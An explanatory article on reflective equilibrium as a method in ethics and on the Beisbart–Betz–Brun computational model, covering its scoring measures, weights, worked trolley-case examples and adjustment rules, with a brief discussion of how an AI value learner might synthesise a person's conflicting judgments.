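# Computational models of reflective equilibrium as a way of constructing values

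## Reflective equilibrium and the idea of constructed values

Reflective equilibrium is a state in which a person's judgments and principles agree after the person has revised each in light of the other. The term is also used for the method of reaching that state. The method comes from the philosophy of logic but is now used mainly in ethics and political philosophy, where it is the dominant method according to the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Reflective Equilibrium*. Since 2021, a small group of philosophers has written the method as an algorithm and run it in computer simulations. Their models bear on the old question in ethics of whether reflection finds values or makes them, and on the newer question of how an AI system could turn a person's conflicting judgments into one set of values to act on.

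### A small case

Maria shares a flat with two other people and has to propose how to split the costs. She thinks everybody should pay the same rent, but also that the tenant of the small, windowless room should pay less. She thinks it would be petty to charge the one who works from home extra for heating. She tries the principle "each pays for what he or she uses". It fits the discount for the windowless room, so she gives up equal rent. But it also implies the heating charge she thought petty. She can accept the charge, or she can keep her judgment and settle for two principles, one for rent (pay for what you use) and one for running costs (equal shares). Either way, her judgments and principles end up in agreement.

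In this method, a judgment is any sentence on the topic that the person accepts, whether particular ("the dark room should cost less") or general ("everybody should pay the same"). In the papers on the formal models, the usual term is "commitment". Maria's initial judgments are the ones she held before she adjusted anything. A principle always covers more than one case, and is a candidate for systematically representing the outlook that a person's judgments express. A theory is a consistent set of principles.

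### Goodman and Rawls

Nelson Goodman described reflective equilibrium, though not by that name, in *The New Riddle of Induction*, a lecture in his 1955 book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*. The lecture is about induction, or reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones, but Goodman starts with deduction. A deduction is valid if it follows the rules of logic, but the rules need justification too, since conforming to arbitrary rules would justify nothing. Goodman thought people justify rules and inferences by adjusting them to each other. They amend a rule if it yields an inference they will not accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule they will not amend. He held that the resulting agreement is the only justification either needs, so the rules do not have to be derived from a self-evident axiom or the nature of the human mind, as some philosophers derive them. He granted that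 this looks circular but called the circle virtuous.

Goodman saw the same mutual adjustment in ordinary definitions. A definition of "fish" has to cover what speakers call fish, but people accept one that excludes whales, against common usage, because it is more useful. He also remarked in passing that there may be alternative sets of equally valid rules, an early hint that this adjustment need not have a single result.

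Critics replied that Goodman trusted existing practice too much. Many people commit the gambler's fallacy, the belief that black is due after a run of red, and a rule is no better for codifying that habit. Norman Daniels, a leading developer of the method after Rawls, answers in the older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* that Goodman never meant to systematise whatever inferences people happen to make, and that a generous reading would include the standards logicians have worked out for good inference. The answer is fair, but it concedes that a match between rules and habits is not enough if nobody has challenged the habits.

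The name comes from the political philosopher John Rawls, who credited Goodman in a footnote to *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls sought principles to govern the basic institutions of a society by asking what people would choose in an "original position", an imagined situation in which nobody knows their own class, talents or idea of a good life. He then compared the resulting principles with convictions he held with great confidence, for instance that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust. He was much less confident about other matters, such as the correct distribution of wealth, and hoped the principles would guide him there. Where principles and convictions clash, one can change the description of the original position or withdraw the conviction, going back and forth until the two match. Even the firmest convictions remain open to revision, and the result may not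 be stable, since a new case or argument can upset it.

In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) allows only considered judgments into the process, meaning those that people make in conditions that favour good judgment. He excludes judgments that people make hesitantly, when upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. If Maria herself works from home, her view that a heating charge would be petty does not qualify.

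Philosophers disagree about this filter. Joseph Raz objected that low confidence in a judgment is a reason to expect it to be dropped during reflection, not a reason to exclude it beforehand. David Lewis would have admitted every judgment, because he held that so-called intuitions are simply opinions. Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, point out that a filter itself needs justification, because whether fear or anger distorts moral judgment is a substantive and partly empirical question. They would leave that question to the theories about sources of judgment that the person consults during reflection. The dispute matters for any computer model because an algorithm starts from a list of initial judgments, and somebody has to decide what belongs on it.

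### Narrow and wide equilibrium

Rawls distinguished two kinds of reflective equilibrium, which philosophers now call narrow and wide, by how much a person considers before settling. In the narrow kind, the person looks only at principles that already fit his or her judgments apart from minor discrepancies, so the outcome describes the person's sense of justice more or less as it was, with some irregularities smoothed out. In the wide kind, the person looks at every principle to which he or she could plausibly conform, together with all the relevant philosophical arguments, and the sense of justice may change radically. Rawls held that moral philosophy is concerned with the wide kind, but doubted that anyone can ever reach it, because nobody can examine all possible principles and arguments. In practice, he compared his own theory with a few familiar rivals.

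Even narrow reflection can change people's moral judgments. Daniels gives the example of rationing medical care by age. Many people at first think this is as unacceptable as rationing by race. Then they notice that everybody ages but nobody changes race, so if a health system treats the old differently over whole lifetimes, it does not create inequalities between persons in the way a racial rule would. Some of them come to accept age rationing under certain conditions. But a utilitarian, a Kantian and a libertarian could each work through many such cases and bring their judgments and principles into agreement, and narrow equilibrium gives them no way to decide between the three results.

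Daniels (1996), in *Wide reflective equilibrium and theory acceptance in ethics*, therefore argued that a moral theory needs more than judgments and principles. He thought consistency between the two was too weak a test when the judgments may reflect only class, culture, self-interest or historical accident. His version of wide equilibrium adds background theories, which are views about what a person is, what morality is for, and how economies and minds work. He also required these theories to have some support of their own. If the only reason to believe a background theory is the judgment that already supports the principle, the theory adds no support. For Maria, a background theory might be a view about what fairness among friends is meant to achieve, and she would need grounds for it other than her dislike of the heating charge.

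The main formal model represents narrow equilibrium, though its makers describe ways to add background theories.

### Values found or values made

Suppose Maria finishes the process with the principle that each person pays for what they use. We can understand what she has achieved in two ways.

On the discovered reading, there was a fact about fair shares all along, and careful adjustment brought her closer to it. Some moral realists, who hold that moral facts do not depend on what anyone thinks, defend reflective equilibrium as a source of evidence about those facts. A psychological variant replaces moral facts with facts about the person. Rawls compared studying someone's sense of justice to studying a speaker's sense of grammar, where linguists look for the rules behind a competence the speaker already has. He saw that the comparison was limited, because a person who meets an attractive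 principle may change their judgments to fit it. Daniels notes that in ethics one can also always ask whether the person should have these principles, a question linguists do not ask about a speaker's grammar.

On the constructed reading, the principle is one of Maria's values because the procedure produced it. This is constructivism about values, the view that people make their values by applying a procedure to their evaluative attitudes, and that the values do not exist independently of those attitudes. Rawls wrote similarly that on a contract doctrine the choice in the original position determines the moral facts, and that the parties even decide how complex those facts will be. In that passage, the choice constructs the moral facts, while reflective equilibrium is used to check the description of the choice. Treating reflective equilibrium itself as the procedure that makes a person's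 values goes a step further, and Rawls was concerned with justice, not with everything a person cares about.

The readings differ on what to do with a firm judgment that conflicts with a principle. If Maria's sense that the charge is petty is evidence of a moral fact, she should not drop it merely because it contradicts a neat principle. She needs some reason to think it mistaken, and until she has one, she might do better to live with the contradiction and hope for a better principle. If her judgments are instead the material from which she makes a set of values to act on, she can drop one because it does not fit with the others, even if it was not an error.

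The discovered and constructed readings are also open to different objections. Richard Brandt complained that nobody has given a reason to think a belief deserves credence just because a person starts out with it, so the outcome may be a coherent fiction. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argued that reflective equilibrium is not enough to justify views that are true or false in the realist's sense. Both objections are strongest against the discovered reading, because it depends on a link between the starting judgments and the facts. The constructed reading does not require this link, but it has trouble with someone who begins with the considered judgment that morality requires killing at random, a case that the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry takes from Kelly and McGrath. Such a person might keep that judgment to the end, and a constructivist would then have to accept that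 these are the person's values or impose limits from outside the procedure. Philosophers also dispute what follows for constructed values if the same person could reach several equilibria.

### Why a value learner needs a procedure

A value learner is an AI system that uses human data to work out what it should aim for. The data can be choices, ratings, corrections or plain statements, and they are usually incomplete and conflicting. In the synthesis step, the system combines them into one usable set of values. For example, Maria's household might use such a system to handle its bills. The system would have her statement from January that everybody should pay the same, her approval in March of a discount for the dark room, and an irritated message about heating.

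Designers who take the discovered reading can treat these items as noisy measurements of values Maria already has. They posit a target, model how her statements stray from it, and compute the best estimate, which should improve with more data. On the constructed reading, no finished set of values exists until the synthesis step has run, so the designers cannot specify the step as "whatever gets closest to her values". They have to specify which judgments go in, what counts as agreement, how much weight a simple principle gets against a judgment she would have to give up, and how to break ties. If they leave one of these choices open, the program will settle it by some default, and that default will partly determine what Maria's values are.

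The blog post *Reflective Equilibria and the Hunt for a Formalized Pragmatism* contrasts normative questions with forecasting. We can compare a forecast with what happened, but normative questions have no observable ground truth, so the post focuses on the process instead of the outcome. The process must be more than explicit. A program that picked one of the consistent subsets of Maria's judgments at random would follow an explicit procedure, but she would have no reason to regard the result as hers. Reflective equilibrium is a more serious candidate because it resembles what people do when they think through such a conflict.

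### From metaphor to algorithm

Philosophers dispute whether reflective equilibrium is a procedure at all. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, complain that even the most elaborate descriptions contain no rules for choosing principles and characterise the end state through vague and metaphorical notions such as coherence and equilibrium. Peter Singer called wide reflective equilibrium "close to vacuous". When shown that some class of judgments is biased, its defenders add the finding to the background theories and carry on as before. Raz concluded that reflective equilibrium is not a method in moral philosophy.

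T. M. Scanlon, one of the method's best-known defenders, thought the charge of emptiness was largely correct but less damaging than it sounds. The method forbids declaring any class of judgments or principles justified in advance, or excluding any class of considered judgments from the start. These restrictions give the method some content, but they don't tell anyone how to resolve a particular conflict. Beisbart and Brun therefore say that an informative account must also state how to adjust when judgments and theory conflict, and what it means for principles to be systematic.

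Writing the method as an algorithm forces an answer, because a computer cannot run an instruction to "go back and forth until things fit". It also changes how people can argue about the method. Brandt also complained that reflective equilibrium is little more than "a re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices". A defender could always reply that revision can go as far as one likes, and each side would be right about some version of the method. Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025), in *Reflective equilibrium*, attribute the inconclusiveness of many such debates to vague descriptions. In the model of Beisbart and colleagues, a number sets how much weight is given to staying faithful to the initial judgments. One can change the number, run the process again and see how much of the starting position survives. Whether Brandt's complaint is true then depends on the setting.

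A proof or simulation of this kind shows what follows from a model's rules, but it cannot show that the rules describe how a sensible person reflects, much less that the resulting values are good. A critic who dislikes a result can blame the model rather than the method, but then has to say which rule is wrong.

Rawls had already listed most of the questions that such models are suited to study, including whether a reflective equilibrium exists, whether it is unique, and whether anyone can reach it. He added that the judgments we begin from, or the course of reflection itself, may affect which equilibrium we reach. An algorithm may stop, or it may keep changing judgments and principles in a circle. If it stops, there may be one possible end state or several. If there are several, the one it reaches may depend on the initial judgments. It may also depend on the route, such as the order in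 which Maria takes up rent and heating or her choice between two equally good revisions, which is called path dependence. Rawls thought it useless to speculate about these matters because they were "far beyond our reach". With a fixed and finite list of sentences, a computer can start the process from hundreds of sets of initial judgments, vary the choices along the way, and count the end states.

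## The main formal model: what it represents and how it scores a set of views

The 2021 model of Beisbart and colleagues consists of a scoring function and a set of rules. The function scores every combination of judgments and theory, and a person follows the rules step by step to combinations with higher scores. The scoring function alone determines which views would be best for a given person to end up with, so one can study it without the rules. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, the web page of a research project that tested the model, describes a Python version and a study in which Richard Lohse used the model to ask when citizens with different worldviews can each justify the same conception of justice.

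### Sentences and arguments

The model represents a topic as a list of sentences. Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, illustrates it with four sentences about trolley cases, which are thought experiments in which somebody can save five people at the cost of one:

- s1: A judge must not frame an innocent person and have them executed, even if this would save five hostages from rioters.
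- s2: A bystander may switch a runaway trolley to a track where it will kill one workman instead of five.
- s3: A bystander on a bridge must not push a fat man into the trolley's path to save the five.
- s4: If the only way to save five people is to kill somebody else, one must let the five die.

The sentence pool contains these four sentences and their negations. N is the number of sentences, not counting the negations, so here it is 4. For each of the four, a person can accept the sentence, accept its negation or take no view. This gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 possible sets of judgments.

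Arguments link the sentences. Each argument has one or more premises and a conclusion, all from the pool, and the conclusion follows deductively. In the example, s4 implies s1, s3 and the negation of s2, written not-s2. Because s4 implies not-s2, anyone who accepts s2 has to reject s4. The pool and the arguments together form the dialectical structure, a term from an earlier framework for analysing debates by Gregor Betz, one of the model's three creators.

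The pool and the arguments stay fixed throughout a run. If Maria thought of splitting the costs by income halfway through her reflection, the model could not consider the idea unless that sentence had been in the pool from the start. Freivogel (2023), in *Virtuously Circular*, a dissertation on the model, notes that the model also leaves out judgments that emerge during reflection because of new information. A new case therefore requires a new pool and a new run.

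All the links are deductive, which is a strong idealisation. A principle can support a judgment without implying it, for instance by making it probable. Beisbart and colleagues reply that the arguments could include inductive ones, with consistency reinterpreted as a kind of coherence, but they leave this to later work. Reinterpreting the symbols would not be enough, because the formulas would still chain probable steps together as if each were certain.

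Background theories appear only implicitly in the model, and its developers suggest two ways to bring them in. The first is to count an argument as valid if it is valid given the background theories, so that "consistent" means "consistent with the background". The second is to put a background theory into the dialectical structure as a fixed set of sentences that neither the judgments nor the theory may contradict. Freivogel thinks that on the first approach the model already goes far beyond narrow equilibrium. But in both versions the background constrains the person's views, and those views never affect the background. The model also cannot check whether background theories have the independent support that Daniels required.

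### Judgments and theories

A person's judgments form a set C of sentences from the pool, and the initial judgments are called C₀. The model requires C to be minimally consistent, which means only that it never contains both a sentence and its negation. C may still contain sentences that contradict each other by implication, as when someone accepts both s2 and s4 although s4 implies not-s2.

A theory T is also a set of sentences from the pool, and its members are its principles. Any sentence can be a principle, even one about a single case, but the theory has to be fully consistent. A theory is fully consistent if it can be extended to a complete set of views, with a stance on every sentence, that never contains both a sentence and its negation and that contains the conclusion of every argument whose premises it contains. The theory {s2, s4} is not fully consistent because it has no such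 extension.

The content of a theory is everything that follows from it, including its own principles. Formally, it is the set of sentences that appear in all of those complete extensions. The content of {s4} is {s1, not-s2, s3, s4}. The content of {s1, s2, s3} is {s1, s2, s3, not-s4}, because s2 rules out s4.

A state is a set of judgments paired with a theory. If we count the empty set, the trolley example allows 81 sets of judgments and 62 theories, which makes 5,022 states. The number of states grows fast with the number of sentences, and Freivogel counts about 2.5 million for a seven-sentence example from the 2021 paper. Real topics are much larger. Tanja Rechnitzer's detailed application of reflective equilibrium to the justification of a precautionary principle involves more than a hundred elements. Freivogel points out that a pool of that size would allow more than 3¹⁰⁰ sets of judgments,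 far too many for a computer to search. The model can therefore give exact answers only about very small topics.

### Account

The score combines three measures, each with a maximum of 1. Account measures how closely the judgments match the content of the theory:

A(C, T) = 1 − (D / N)²

D is the total of the penalties assigned by comparing the person's stance on each of the N sentences with the theory's. This total is a weighted Hamming distance. An ordinary Hamming distance counts the places where two lists differ, while a weighted one penalizes some differences more than others. Faithfulness uses the same kind of total to compare the initial judgments with the current ones, with one penalty changed.

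| Result of the comparison | Penalty in account (judgments, then content of the theory) | Penalty in faithfulness (initial judgments, then current ones) |
|---|---|---|
| Both take the same stance, or neither takes one | 0 | 0 |
| Only the second takes a stance | 0.3 | 0 |
| Only the first takes a stance | 1 | 1 |
| They contradict each other | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the person accepts s1, s2 and s3 and tries the theory {s4}. The theory matches the person's views on s1 and s3. It contradicts their view on s2, which adds 1 to D. It also includes s4, on which they have no view, and this adds 0.3. So D is 1.3, and account is 1 − (1.3 / 4)², or about 0.894.

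The penalty of 0.3 gives the person a reason to accept what the theory implies. Beisbart and colleagues say that this fits Goodman's talk of agreement between rules and inferences, since that agreement is incomplete while the theory implies things the person has not accepted. More surprisingly, a theory loses the same amount whether it contradicts a judgment or implies nothing about it. One could penalize contradictions more, as Freivogel does in a separate measure of how far two people's views differ, where a contradiction counts twice as much as a sentence on which only one of them has a view.

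Squaring also makes each further penalty lower account by more than the last. With four sentences, the first full penalty lowers account by 0.0625, the second by a further 0.1875 and the third by a further 0.3125. The model's designers say that small departures from a perfect match should make almost no difference, while further failures should count for more when the match is already poor. This describes the effect of squaring but hardly justifies it. Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, call the square "not motivated" and test a linear version, 1 − x in place of 1 − x², alongside the original.

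In this model, a theory accounts for a judgment if it implies that judgment. One can object that this condition is too weak, because if accounting for a judgment means explaining it, some deductions do not qualify. Goodman's example was the invented predicate "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green and to other things if they are blue. Generalisations about grue things imply many observations but explain none of them. The model's developers reply that one can exclude such predicates from the sentence pool.

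### Systematicity

Systematicity measures how much a theory implies relative to its number of principles:

S(T) = 1 − ((number of principles − 1) / number of sentences in the content)²

An empty theory scores 0. Two principles that together imply seven sentences, including themselves, score 1 − (1/7)², or about 0.980. Two principles that imply nothing beyond themselves score 1 − (1/2)², or 0.75. Theories therefore score higher when a few principles imply many sentences, which discourages people from simply relisting all their judgments as principles.

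A theory can only use sentences from the pool. Beisbart and colleagues use this restriction to answer the objection that ten principles could be joined with "and" and counted as one, since the joined sentence may not be in the pool. The model also treats each sentence as a unit without internal structure, so a short rule and a rule with twelve exceptions count the same. They give a similar answer to the objection that simplicity depends on more than the number of principles. They would keep complicated principles out of the pool and include sentences that classify single cases, so that a principle that classifies many cases gets credit for implying many sentences.

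These replies work, but they leave part of the judgment about simplicity to whoever writes the pool rather than to the formula. If Maria's pool contains "each pays for what they use, except for heating" as one sentence, the model will count it as just as simple as the rule without the exception.

The formula also has the weakness that it gives every theory with a single principle a perfect score of 1, however little the theory implies, because the numerator is 1 − 1 = 0. It rates {s4}, which settles all four trolley cases, the same as {s1}, which settles only its own. Freivogel and Cacean discuss several alternative measures in an appendix because of shortcomings in the original. They call an outcome "trivial" when a person ends up with one judgment and a theory consisting of that same sentence.

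### Faithfulness

Faithfulness measures how far the current judgments preserve the initial ones:

F(C | C₀) = 1 − (D / N)²

Here D uses the last column of the table. Dropping or reversing an initial judgment carries a penalty of 1. Adding a judgment on a sentence where the person had no initial view carries no penalty, because all the initial judgments remain. The comparison is always with the initial judgments, not those of the previous step, so changes are penalized even if they are made gradually over many steps.

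Beisbart and colleagues give two reasons for including this measure. First, the initial judgments may have some credibility, which helps to justify the result. Second, the initial judgments fix the topic, so someone who moves too far from them has changed the subject. The first reason fits better if values are discovered than if they are constructed. If they are constructed, a simpler reason is that without some tie to the person's initial judgments, it is unclear why the result should count as that person's values.

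The model does not represent how strongly a person holds a judgment. It treats someone who is certain about the judge and hesitant about the switch the same as someone with the opposite attitudes. The model's makers call this an obvious limitation. They say they could easily give each judgment its own weight in account and faithfulness, but left such weights out to keep the number of free settings low. Freivogel agrees that the change is technically simple, but asks how the weights would be found, whether they are probabilities, and whether they change during reflection. The gap is serious for anyone who wants to construct values with the model, since people who have to give something up usually start with what they care about least.

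### The achievement function

The achievement function Z adds up the three measures:

Z(C, T | C₀) = α_A · A(C, T) + α_S · S(T) + α_F · F(C | C₀)

The three α's are the weights of account, systematicity and faithfulness. They are non-negative and sum to 1, so Z cannot exceed 1 either. Systematicity depends only on the theory and faithfulness only on the judgments, so only account connects the theory and the judgments. If its weight is zero, the best state pairs a maximally systematic theory with the unchanged initial judgments, even if they are unrelated.

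A global optimum is a state that no other state scores higher than on Z. At least one exists because the number of states is finite, and several can tie. Which states are global optima depends on the dialectical structure, the initial judgments and the weights. Freivogel calls these three together an epistemic situation and proposes that philosophers always report an equilibrium together with its epistemic situation.

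Not every global optimum counts as an equilibrium in the model. A full equilibrium is a global optimum in which the theory implies every judgment and nothing else. A weaker kind of equilibrium requires only that the judgments and the theory of a global optimum be consistent with each other. Both definitions exclude some global optima, because Z weighs agreement between judgments and theory against other things, so an optimum can lack some of that agreement.

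### The trolley example worked through

Freivogel starts with a person who accepts s1, s2 and s3 and has no view on s4. These judgments are consistent, but s4, the one principle that would cover all the cases, contradicts s2. With weights of 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, the person ends up with the theory {s4} and the judgments {s1, not-s2, s3, s4}, which is a full equilibrium. The person now thinks the bystander must not switch the trolley. Freivogel gives this result without the scores, so the figures that follow were calculated separately using the formulas.

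In this state the judgments are exactly the content of the theory, so account is 1. There is one principle, so systematicity is 1. The person has reversed one of the three initial judgments, so faithfulness is 1 − (1/4)² = 0.9375. The total is

0.55 × 1 + 0.35 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.9375 = 0.99375, or about 0.994.

The person could instead keep all three judgments and use them as principles. Since s2 implies not-s4, he or she also has to accept not-s4 for a perfect match, which costs nothing in faithfulness. Account and faithfulness are then both 1. The theory has three principles and a content of four sentences, so systematicity is 1 − (2/4)² = 0.75. The total is

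0.55 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.75 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.9125, or about 0.913.

If the person left not-s4 out, the total would be slightly lower, at about 0.909.

A third possibility is to adopt s4 as both theory and judgment but also keep s2. The theory then contradicts one judgment, so account is 0.9375, while systematicity and faithfulness are 1. With Freivogel's weights, this state scores about 0.966. The next table compares the three states under three sets of weights, given in the order account, systematicity, faithfulness.

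| State | 0.55 / 0.35 / 0.10 | 0.20 / 0.10 / 0.70 | 0.50 / 0.05 / 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up s2: theory {s4}, judgments {s1, not-s2, s3, s4} | **0.994** | 0.956 | 0.972 |
| Keep three principles: theory {s1, s2, s3}, judgments {s1, s2, s3, not-s4} | 0.913 | 0.975 | **0.988** |
| Keep the contradiction: theory {s4}, judgments {s1, s2, s3, s4} | 0.966 | **0.988** | 0.969 |

The bold figure in each column marks the only global optimum under those weights. Each of the three states loses points on just one measure. Giving up s2 lowers the score by a sixteenth of the faithfulness weight, keeping the contradiction lowers it by a sixteenth of the account weight, and keeping three principles lowers it by a quarter of the systematicity weight. No other state can score higher than the best of these three. The person should therefore give up s2 if faithfulness has less weight than account and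 less than four times the weight of systematicity.

In the middle column, where faithfulness has a weight of 0.70, the best state's judgments contradict its theory. The optimum also adds a contradiction to the person's judgments, which were consistent at the start. Accepting s4 does not reduce faithfulness and improves the match with the theory, while dropping s2 would lower the score more than the contradiction does. Freivogel notes in general terms that the model can sacrifice consistency between judgments and theory when faithfulness weighs heavily. Under the makers' definitions, such an optimum does not count as an equilibrium, even of the weaker sort, so this person has no equilibrium at all with these weights. Somebody who wanted to act on the result would find that the theory forbids switching the trolley and the judgments permit it.

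The unexplained square affects this case too. The original model gives the contradictory state the highest score. In the linear version, with the same views and the same weights of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.70, that state ties at 0.95 with a full equilibrium that keeps three principles.

The weakness in the systematicity measure appears even with Freivogel's weights. If the person gave up s2 and s3 and kept only s1, with s1 as the theory, account and systematicity would be 1 and faithfulness 0.75. The total would be 0.975, higher than the 0.913 for keeping all three judgments and listing each as a separate principle. Neither is the best state here, but giving up two of the three judgments could score highest on a topic with no principle as strong as s4.

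### What the weights decide

The weights don't affect which state is best when the three measures don't conflict. Freivogel proves that a state which scores 1 under some set of positive weights is a global optimum under every set, because it must be perfect on all three measures. In all other cases the weights can decide the outcome. In the table's three columns, the same person with the same initial judgments ends up condemning switching the trolley under one set of weights, permitting it under another, and both condemning and permitting it under a third.

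Some weights make the model useless. Freivogel and Cacean point out that if faithfulness has zero weight, the global optima are exactly the theories with a single principle, each paired with its own content. In the trolley example, the principle that a judge may frame an innocent person to save the hostages would then score as well as s4, even though the person initially rejected that principle.

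Between such extremes the results can be fairly stable. The 2021 paper uses weights of 0.35, 0.55 and 0.10, which favour systematicity over account. With these weights, giving up s2 is still the only optimum in the trolley example, and its score is still 0.994. Beisbart and colleagues also prove that if two sets of weights produce the same global optima, every mixture of the two does too. One can therefore map the regions in which the result stays the same without testing all the weights in between.

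How often a global optimum is also a full equilibrium depends on the model's settings. Freivogel and Cacean randomly generated 4,000 combinations of arguments and initial judgments, for pools of six to nine sentences without negations, and scored them under 36 sets of weights. Only 11.5 percent of the global optima in the original model were full equilibria, compared with 27.5 percent in the linear version. These figures understate how well the model does with carefully chosen weights, because they pool all 36 sets, including some that few people would defend, and give more influence to sets that produce many tied optima. Still, a high score does not guarantee that a person's judgments and principles agree.

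Beisbart and colleagues describe three positions on how to choose the weights and do not settle on one. The first is that particular weights, or a small range of them, are part of what reflective equilibrium means. The second is that the weights depend on the topic and context. The third is that each person chooses their own weights. This would let the model cover more of the ways people change their minds, but the model would then provide little specific guidance, and its results might seem arbitrary.

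Freivogel searched the whole range of weights for settings under which the adjustment process tends to reach full equilibria, and chose 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10. This is sensible for studying how the method behaves when it works well. It would be an odd way to choose weights for constructing somebody's values, because it favors weights that produce tidy results, regardless of whether the person would rather give up a judgment or accept a third principle. People differ on that, and one could find out the person's preference before starting the calculation. The model cannot supply this preference, because the weights must be set before it can compare any two states.

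## How the model adjusts judgments and principles, and where it stops

Beisbart and colleagues also gave their model rules for adjusting judgments and principles, because a ranking of states doesn't specify how to reach a good one. These rules turn the back-and-forth that Goodman and Rawls described into a sequence of small optimisation problems.

### The rules

A run begins with the person's initial judgments and any theory at all. The person then alternates between two revisions:

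1. Revise the theory. The person keeps the current judgments and adopts the theory that scores highest with them. This choice only balances account against systematicity.
2. Revise the judgments. The person keeps the new theory and adopts the judgments that score highest with it. This choice only balances account against faithfulness.

When several options tie for the highest score, the person keeps the current theory or set of judgments if it is among them, and otherwise picks one at random. The run stops at a fixed point, when neither revising the theory nor revising the judgments changes anything. The starting theory hardly matters, because the first revision replaces it unless it already ties for best.

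The model takes much bigger steps than a real person would. At each step, it compares every possible theory, or every possible set of judgments, and may replace the old one entirely. Goodman described people amending one rule or rejecting one inference at a time. Beisbart and colleagues accept that their rules depart from this piecemeal process, and suggest a simple remedy of changing at most one judgment per step. They also stress that one can change the rules without changing the scoring function.

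### Why every run ends

Two short proofs settle part of what Rawls thought was beyond reach. The first shows that the score never falls, because at each revision the person picks the best option from a list that includes the current one. Ties go to the current option, so any change raises the score. A fixed point that differs from the initial state therefore scores higher than that state.

The second proof shows that every run reaches a fixed point. Each change of state raises the score, and a given state always has the same score, so a run can never return to a state it has left. Because the number of states is finite, the run must eventually stop.

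The tie rule is essential because if the person chose at random among all tied options, a run could move between states of equal value for a long time. The proofs also require the pool, the arguments, the weights and the initial judgments to stay the same throughout the run. If Maria hears a new argument about heating halfway through, the scores before and after can't be compared, and she needs a new run.

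Neither proof shows that the fixed point is a global optimum. The person changes either the theory or the judgments, never both at once, and a better state may require changing both together. Freivogel and Cacean compare the states to the squares of a chessboard on which the person can see only the current row or the current column. The best square in both may still be far from the best square on the board.

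### One run, step by step

Beisbart and colleagues illustrate the rules with a pool of seven sentences that have no particular content. Sentences s1 and s2 are rival principles. The first implies s3, s4, s5 and not-s6, while the second implies s5, s6, s7 and not-s4. They agree about s5 but contradict each other about s4 and s6, so they cannot both belong to one theory.

In the paper's case C, the person accepts s3 through s7 and has no view on the principles. These judgments are consistent, but each principle fits only some of them. The weights are 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. The paper describes the run but gives no scores, so the scores in the table come from applying the model's formulas to each state.

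| Step | Theory | Judgments | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Revise the theory | {s2, s3} | {s3, s4, s5, s6, s7} | 0.9705 |
| 2. Revise the judgments | {s2, s3} | {not-s1, s2, s3, not-s4, s5, s6, s7} | 0.9867 |
| 3. Revise the theory | {s2} | {not-s1, s2, s3, not-s4, s5, s6, s7} | 0.9908 |
| 4. Revise the judgments | {s2} | {not-s1, s2, not-s4, s5, s6, s7} | 0.9918 |
| 5 and 6. Try both again | {s2} | {not-s1, s2, not-s4, s5, s6, s7} | 0.9918 |

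In step 1, the person adopts s2 as a principle, which covers three of the five judgments, and adds s3 to cover a fourth. The theory {s1, s7} would have done equally well, so the model chooses between the two theories at random. In step 2, the person accepts everything that {s2, s3} implies, so they accept s2 and reverse their judgment on s4.

Judgments and theory now match perfectly, but the run continues because the theory still contains s3, a principle that lowers systematicity and implies nothing but itself. The person removes s3 in step 3, although it had seemed worth including in step 1. Because the formulas use squares, one more failure would have lowered account by about 0.086 in step 1, when the theory already fitted the judgments badly, but lowers it by only 0.020 in step 3, when the fit is perfect. Removing s3 raises systematicity by 0.020 in both steps. With the weights applied,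 the loss in account outweighs the gain in systematicity in step 1 but not in step 3.

In step 4, the person also gives up s3 as a judgment, and this is a very close decision. The theory stays the same, so only account and faithfulness count:

- Keeping s3 leaves one judgment that the theory does not imply and one initial judgment that the person has reversed. The weighted sum is 0.35 × 48/49 + 0.10 × 48/49, or about 0.4408.
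- Dropping s3 gives a perfect match but a second departure from the initial judgments. The weighted sum is 0.35 × 1 + 0.10 × 45/49, or about 0.4418.

The difference is about a thousandth. Because of the square, the second departure lowers faithfulness three times as much as the first, so the person drops s3 only if account weighs more than three times as much as faithfulness. Here it weighs 3.5 times as much. Raising the weight of faithfulness from 0.10 to 0.12 and lowering that of systematicity to 0.53 would make the person keep s3. The run would then end with a judgment that the theory neither implies nor rules out, so it would not reach a full equilibrium.

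Beisbart and colleagues report that their weights lie inside a larger region of weights that all give the same results. That may well be so, but in this case the weights are close to the edge of the region. Someone using the model to decide what Maria values would need a reason to prefer a faithfulness weight of 0.10 to one of 0.12, and it is hard to imagine one.

With the paper's weights, the final state is a global optimum and a full equilibrium. A second optimum is its mirror image, which the run would have reached from {s1, s7}. The runs in the paper's three other cases also end quickly at a global optimum. In one of them, the person starts by accepting s2, s3, s4 and s5, which are inconsistent because s2 implies not-s4. The person ends up replacing s2 with s1.

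### How a run can stop too early

The same example shows how a run can miss the optimum with weights of 0.50 for account, 0.40 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. The first two steps are the same as before. In step 3, account now outweighs systematicity, so removing s3 from the theory would lower the score. Removing it from the judgments alone would also lower the score. The run stops at the theory {s2, s3}, with a score of about 0.9898.

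Removing s3 from the theory and the judgments at the same time would raise the score to about 0.9918, but the rules do not allow that move. The other outcome of the random draw leads to a mirror-image state where the process also gets stuck, so with these weights no run from this starting point reaches a global optimum.

Nothing seems wrong to the person in this state. The judgments match the content of the theory exactly, and no single revision would improve the state. It falls short of a full equilibrium only because a better state exists, which the person could find only by examining combinations that the rules never reach.

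Whether this is a defect depends on what justifies the result. Beisbart and colleagues distinguish two views. A consequentialist about the method holds that the rules are only a means of reaching states that score well, so a run that stops before reaching one has failed. A proceduralist holds that following the right rules justifies the outcome, whatever it is. The paper leans towards the consequentialist view and adds that other rules might reach optima more often.

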